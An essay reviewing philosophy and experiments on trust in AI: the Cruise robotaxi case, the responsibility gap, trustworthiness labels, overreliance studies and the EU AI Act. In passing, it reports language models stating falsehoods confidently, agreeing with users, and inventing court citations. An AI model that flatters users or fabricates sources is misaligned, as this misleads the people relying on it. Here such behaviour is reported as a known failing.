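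All three tests apply to the developer. It is competent if it can build and test the product properly, and reliable if it consistently fixes faults and keeps its commitments. It is honest if it discloses what it knows, including results that could cost it sales. Honesty matters most to outsiders because much of their evidence about the machine comes from the developer. If the company that sells the cancer program hides its failed trials, the hospital will probably misjudge the program's competence and reliability.

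### The Cruise collision

In 2018, Bryson offered driverless cars as proof that accountability works. She wrote that after every death a car had caused, the world knew within a week what it had perceived and why it acted as it did, and the companies answered for it. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a good test of the general claim, although the victim survived.

A human driver hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The car's cameras filmed this, and investigators used its data to determine that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and responded by moving the car out of traffic.

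Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff intended to rely on the full video to show what happened, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and no one from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the car's first stop, and that it heard about the rest from another agency.

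On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal regulator. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

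Bryson was right that the company would answer for what happened, but the dragging took three weeks, not one, to become public. Cruise made all three payments for what it had told regulators, or failed to tell them, not for the collision itself. The payments totaled about $2.1 million, small beside the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into Cruise, and did far less damage than losing the permits.

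The case also shows why records are not enough if a company is dishonest. The full video existed from the first night, but it led to penalties only because people outside Cruise learned what was in it and had the power to act. Bryson recognises that digital technology makes it easy to delete or obscure records, and suggests that the law could treat poor record-keeping as negligence and needless obscurity as a deliberate evasion of responsibility.

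Such rules would help, but they work only once someone discovers the evasion. The Cruise collision happened on a public street and left an injured woman and a video that several agencies had asked about. But if the evidence that a chatbot was giving some users dangerous advice were in a company's private logs, the company might be the only one to know. To find out, outsiders would need inspectors who can demand the logs, employees willing to speak up, or a company that tells the truth unprompted. Bryson and Theodorou think the technical and legal problems are fairly well understood, and that the real difficulty is finding the political will to assign and maintain accountability.

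### The responsibility gap

This assumes that a machine's makers can fairly be blamed for what it does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias denied this in 2004. People are normally responsible for what they control, but a learning machine changes its behaviour in ways its makers neither chose nor foresaw. In a passage that Ryan quotes, Matthias concludes that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

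Ryan argues, as he does about carmakers, that a machine's autonomy does not excuse its maker. Some fear that holding companies responsible would slow progress by making developers cautious. Ryan replies that companies should be liable if liability makes them take more care over safety.

This is a good argument about who should pay, but Matthias was asking who deserves blame. The law often separates the two. In many places, the owner of a dangerous animal must compensate anyone it injures, even if the owner did nothing wrong. Ryan's answer shows that society can close the gap in liability, but there may still be harms for which no one is to blame.

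Bryson's point about design narrows that remainder. People at Cruise decided how the car should respond to a side impact, how to test that response, and when to put the car on the road. They can be to blame for those decisions even though none of them decided to drag a pedestrian or controlled the car at the moment of the crash.

Her liability rule, however, has a gap of its own. If a company is liable unless it can prove due diligence, a careful company pays nothing when its system causes harm that no reasonable test would have revealed, and the victim bears the loss. Yet she also writes that the manufacturer or operator must be accountable for *any* damage a product causes. That would require the law to make companies pay even when they can prove due diligence.

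### Trusting networks and organisations

People often trust whole groups or networks, not just one person or one machine. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani, whose 2011 paper Ryan discusses, start from Margaret Urban Walker's idea of default trust. People expect others in their city, or the staff of a hospital, to behave properly without knowing most of their names. Buechner and Tavani extend this idea to networks that include software. In their view, someone who bids in an eBay auction can trust the whole network she depends on, including the algorithms as well as the developers and support staff.

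Ryan replies that the eBay user trusts the company and its staff but only relies on the website. He supports this with Buechner and Tavani's own example of a passenger who gets poor service and resents the airline but no particular employee. If trusting an airline doesn't mean trusting each member of its crew, then trusting eBay doesn't mean trusting its algorithms. This is a fair reply to the claim that people trust the AI itself. But the passenger still trusts an organisation that depends on machines, and bad software could make that trust a mistake.

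According to Kelp and Simion's summary of Fei Song's 2023 reply to them, people can and should trust a network if the members capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the remaining parts are reliable. This would let patients trust a hospital that uses diagnostic AI without having to trust the AI.

Kelp and Simion argue, first, that if it sounds odd to say a machine has betrayed us, it sounds just as odd to say a network has. Song could answer that a network includes people who made commitments and can apologise for breaking them. Their second objection is more serious. A network can treat a group unjustly even when all the network's people mean well and its machines work perfectly, and on Song's account people should still trust it.

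Suppose a hospital gives extra care to the patients a program predicts will cost the most. Poorer patients have had less treatment in the past, so the program predicts that they will cost less, and the hospital doesn't give them the extra care. They have good reason not to trust this arrangement, even though the nurses are kind and the predictions are accurate.

The objection succeeds against Song's condition as stated, because the fault lies in how the parts fit together, so someone has to be responsible for the whole system. We can apply O'Neill's tests to the whole system too, by asking whether the hospital's managers checked who received the extra care, published what they found and changed the rule. A hospital whose managers did so would deserve more trust than one with equally kind nurses whose managers never checked.

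The people affected may notice such a problem first. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that people trust a combination of institutions, professionals and ways of holding them to account, never an AI system alone. People who have experienced discrimination can have good reason to distrust a system that meets every formal standard. The paper draws on the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which sees people as constituted by their relationships, to argue that developers should involve communities from the design stage onwards. In the hospital example, poorer patients could then challenge the use of cost as a measure of need before the program decided anyone's care.

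## Whether the label leads people to trust AI too much

Ryan worries that people who call AI trustworthy will attribute human qualities to it or excuse its makers. Whether the label leads to overtrust is a psychological question, and the worry is justified only if four claims are all true: the word makes people think of AI as an agent, thinking of it that way raises their trust, the extra trust changes what they do, and that change causes harm. Researchers have mostly tested these claims one at a time.

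### How to measure overtrust

Overtrust is relying on a system more than its performance warrants. Frequent reliance is not necessarily overtrust, because people should nearly always follow an excellent adviser. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measure how well people rely on AI advice. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so an experimenter must know which advice was correct to measure either.

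Suppose a program tells a doctor whether each of 100 patients needs a biopsy, and it is right about 80 of them. She responds as follows:

| | Program right (80 cases) | Program wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the advice | 76 | 15 |
| Doctor rejects the advice | 4 | 5 |

She rejects 4 of the 80 right answers (5%) and follows 15 of the 20 wrong ones (75%). Since each answer is yes or no, rejecting a wrong answer leaves her with the right one, so she decides correctly in 76 + 5 = 81 cases. If she had followed the program blindly, she would have been right in 80. Her checking therefore adds only one more correct decision per 100 patients.

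A questionnaire could easily miss this. The doctor might sincerely report only moderate trust in the program, because she remembers the nine times she overruled it. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings do not show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Many researchers therefore use "trust" for the attitude and "overreliance" for the behaviour.

### Whether the word suggests an agent

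People seem to find it natural to talk about trusting AI. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) cite a preprint in which participants said "I trust the AI" makes sense but "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five" do not. The participants also thought AI can have good intentions.

The comparison with the moon is weak evidence that people regard AI as an agent. "I trust the moon" may sound odd just because there is nothing to trust the moon to do. A car or a climbing rope would be a better comparison, since people do say they trust those. The belief that AI can have good intentions is stronger evidence, since few people would say that of a rope. But if people already believe this, an official label may not add much.

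Everett and colleagues suggest how the label "trustworthy AI" could lead people to trust AI too much. Research in linguistics indicates that when someone uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar way, listeners tend to carry over parts of its usual meaning. People who hear the label might then attribute to AI the goodwill and responsibility of a trustworthy person.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested the effect of the label. They recruited 478 people online and gave one group a definition of "trustworthy AI" and the other a definition of "reliable AI", attributing both to experts. Everyone then read the same three stories about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer, with only the label changed. Participants rated how much the AI was to blame and how confident they would be using it, then answered eight questions about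 such technology in general.

The group that read about trustworthy AI agreed more strongly than the other group that automotive AI technologies "care about our well-being", with about 1.6 times the odds of giving a higher rating. Critics of the label would expect this effect, but the word "trustworthy" may not have caused it. This group had read a definition in which trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", which could have suggested the idea of caring to them.

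They also expected the technology to be easier to learn, but this result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. With eight separate questions and no real effects, there would be about a one in three chance of getting at least one significant result.

Calling AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made no detectable difference to general trust, perceived competence or intention to use the technology. Dorsch and Deroy had expected people to blame "trustworthy" AI less, but blame did not change either, with average ratings of 3.50 and 3.52 out of 5. They conclude that companies and officials would lose nothing by calling AI reliable instead. However, both groups read a favourable label, so the experiment cannot show the effect of either word compared with no label.

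### Whether certification raises trust

Most other experiments concern certificates and seals. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 others. They concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively and ease worries about privacy and data protection.

In a later study, *In seal we trust?*, however, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This suggests that a seal passes on trust in its issuer, so it may do little to raise trust among people who do not know or respect that institution. Participants understood the seals for mathematical verification least, yet wanted that kind of check most.

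Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, measured people's behaviour as well as their feelings. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. One group had a program with no stated quality checks. A second had a program certified by TÜV, which Germans know for car inspections, and a third had a program with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

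Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.16 for the unchecked program, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the proven one. Participants gave about €51,700 to the unchecked program, €54,500 to the certified one and €56,000 to the proven one, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The proof did raise participants' ratings of how well they understood the program, from 2.95 without any checks to 3.30 with it, although most customers wouldn't understand the proof itself. A label that makes people feel better informed than they are could be a problem even if their trust stays the same.

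The wording may have weakened the labels, since the researchers told participants that the certificate did not ensure that the program worked correctly, a disclaimer few real advertisements would include. Other studies have found that labels increase trust in AI. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one possible explanation for the mixed results: labels help most when a system seems moderately trustworthy, and less when it already seems very good or very bad.

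### From stated trust to behaviour

In the investment experiment, participants who reported more trust in the programs also gave them more money, and trust accounted for 24% of the variation in the sums. But participants answered the questions about trust after choosing how much to invest, so some may have reported high trust because they had just committed a large sum. They also weren't risking their own money.

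Studies of moral advice show that AI can influence people who say they distrust it. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people from several cultures reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Wolff, in a doctoral dissertation, used nine dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Advice to follow the moral rule against sacrificing someone moved people towards refusing, whereas advice to save the greater number had little effect. Whether the advice came from AI or a human made no meaningful difference.

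In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." When participants went along with the robot, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Someone can be persuaded by an argument without trusting whoever made it, and this need not be a mistake. But participants may also have underestimated how much the robot's advice influenced them, and their explanations are not enough to tell which is true.

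People also often say they trust a system and then do not use it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on AI to save time or effort. A tired employee may paste in a chatbot's answer with no view on whether it deserves trust. Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" in official documents would not stop that.

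### When people follow bad advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

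The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random. In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people changed their answer in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from 72% on their first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, which had 423 participants, people changed their answer in 67% of these cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

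These participants relied on the robot far more than its performance warranted, but they were not necessarily foolish. They were unsure of their own answers, and no one told them which decisions had been right, so they could not easily tell that the robot was guessing. Listening to a second opinion is often sensible in that position. Soldiers also use very different procedures to identify targets.

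The second experiment also offers evidence on whether people overtrust machines because they seem like agents. Participants gave way in 68% of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid and in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. If a face, a voice and gestures add so little, the label probably adds even less, at least for a task like this one.

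People can also follow bad advice from language models. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT that they could consult if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

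The trial was small, and it compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Some of the 12-point gap may therefore come from good advice helping one group rather than errors harming the other. Still, the result suggests that training does not fully protect professionals from bad advice.

Language models invite overreliance even when no one calls them trustworthy. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the models state false things in the same fluent, confident style as true ones, they tend to agree with the user, and their skill at one task makes people expect skill at others. In one well-known incident, lawyers filed a court brief that cited six cases a language model had invented.

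AI advice can also affect how responsible people feel. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. The cadets worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. Both systems influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible with either one. However, an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in the difficult cases. The cadets' reports are a reason for caution about any plan that relies on a human operator to answer for a machine's decisions, whether or not the machine is labelled trustworthy.

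### What the EU AI Act calls trustworthy

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, partly to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at Oxford, argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that the law confuses being trustworthy with having acceptable risks. The Act sorts systems by risk. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must reduce the risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable". A system that passes counts as trustworthy for the law's purposes.

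Laux and his co-authors consider this view of trust too simple. For example, citizens' trust in a public body's AI depends on how they regard that body as well as on the chance that the system will fail. They warn that the EU may be overstating what its rules can do, and that people may trust a system more or less than it deserves.

The word "acceptable" also doesn't specify acceptable to whom. An employer may find it acceptable that a screening program wrongly rejects a few good applicants, while the applicants may not. But the mismatch that Laux and his co-authors fear need not be overtrust. Certificates often leave trust unchanged, and Everett and colleagues advise policymakers not to assume that the public will trust a system because it complies with the rules. The Act requires high-risk systems to carry the "CE" mark, which also appears on toys and toasters and does not include the word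 "trustworthy".

Article 14 of the Act addresses overreliance directly, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

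Knowing that AI can be wrong may not be enough to prevent overreliance. The robot in the drone experiment told participants that it could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had studied how to evaluate AI critically, yet both groups were still misled. Holbrook and colleagues suggest changing the procedure, by making people think for a set time before they see the advice or by showing it only when they ask. Such measures reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals.

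### The cost of too little trust

Too little trust can also do harm, as Kelp and Simion argue in the case of accurate cancer-detection programs. Their argument depends on the psychological claim that patients may refuse to rely on a program they do not trust.

The evidence for that claim is mixed. The investors who reported less trust handed over less money, but people took moral advice from AI they said they distrusted. It is also unclear whether the word "trustworthy" would help patients, since drivers were no more willing to use automotive AI described as "trustworthy" than AI described as "reliable". A visible mistake probably matters more than the label. Everett and colleagues report that trust drops quickly when people see an algorithm fail, especially at something they consider easy. A patient who hears that a program missed an obvious tumour may refuse to use it even if it misses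 fewer tumours than her doctor.

Efforts to prevent overtrust can therefore do harm. Suppose the doctor with the biopsy program becomes warier, and now follows only 60 of its 80 right answers and 5 of its 20 wrong ones. She follows 25% of the wrong answers instead of 75%, which avoids 10 mistakes. But she also rejects 20 right answers, 16 more than before, so her correct decisions fall from 81 to 75. Her caution does more good than harm only if wrongly following the program is, on average, more than 1.6 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it.

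A patient has to consider more than accuracy. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that distrust can be justified when people have good reason to believe that someone is using a system against their interests. If an insurer used the cancer program to find customers whose cover it could cancel, those customers would have reason to distrust the program however accurate it was, and better evidence of its accuracy would strengthen that reason.
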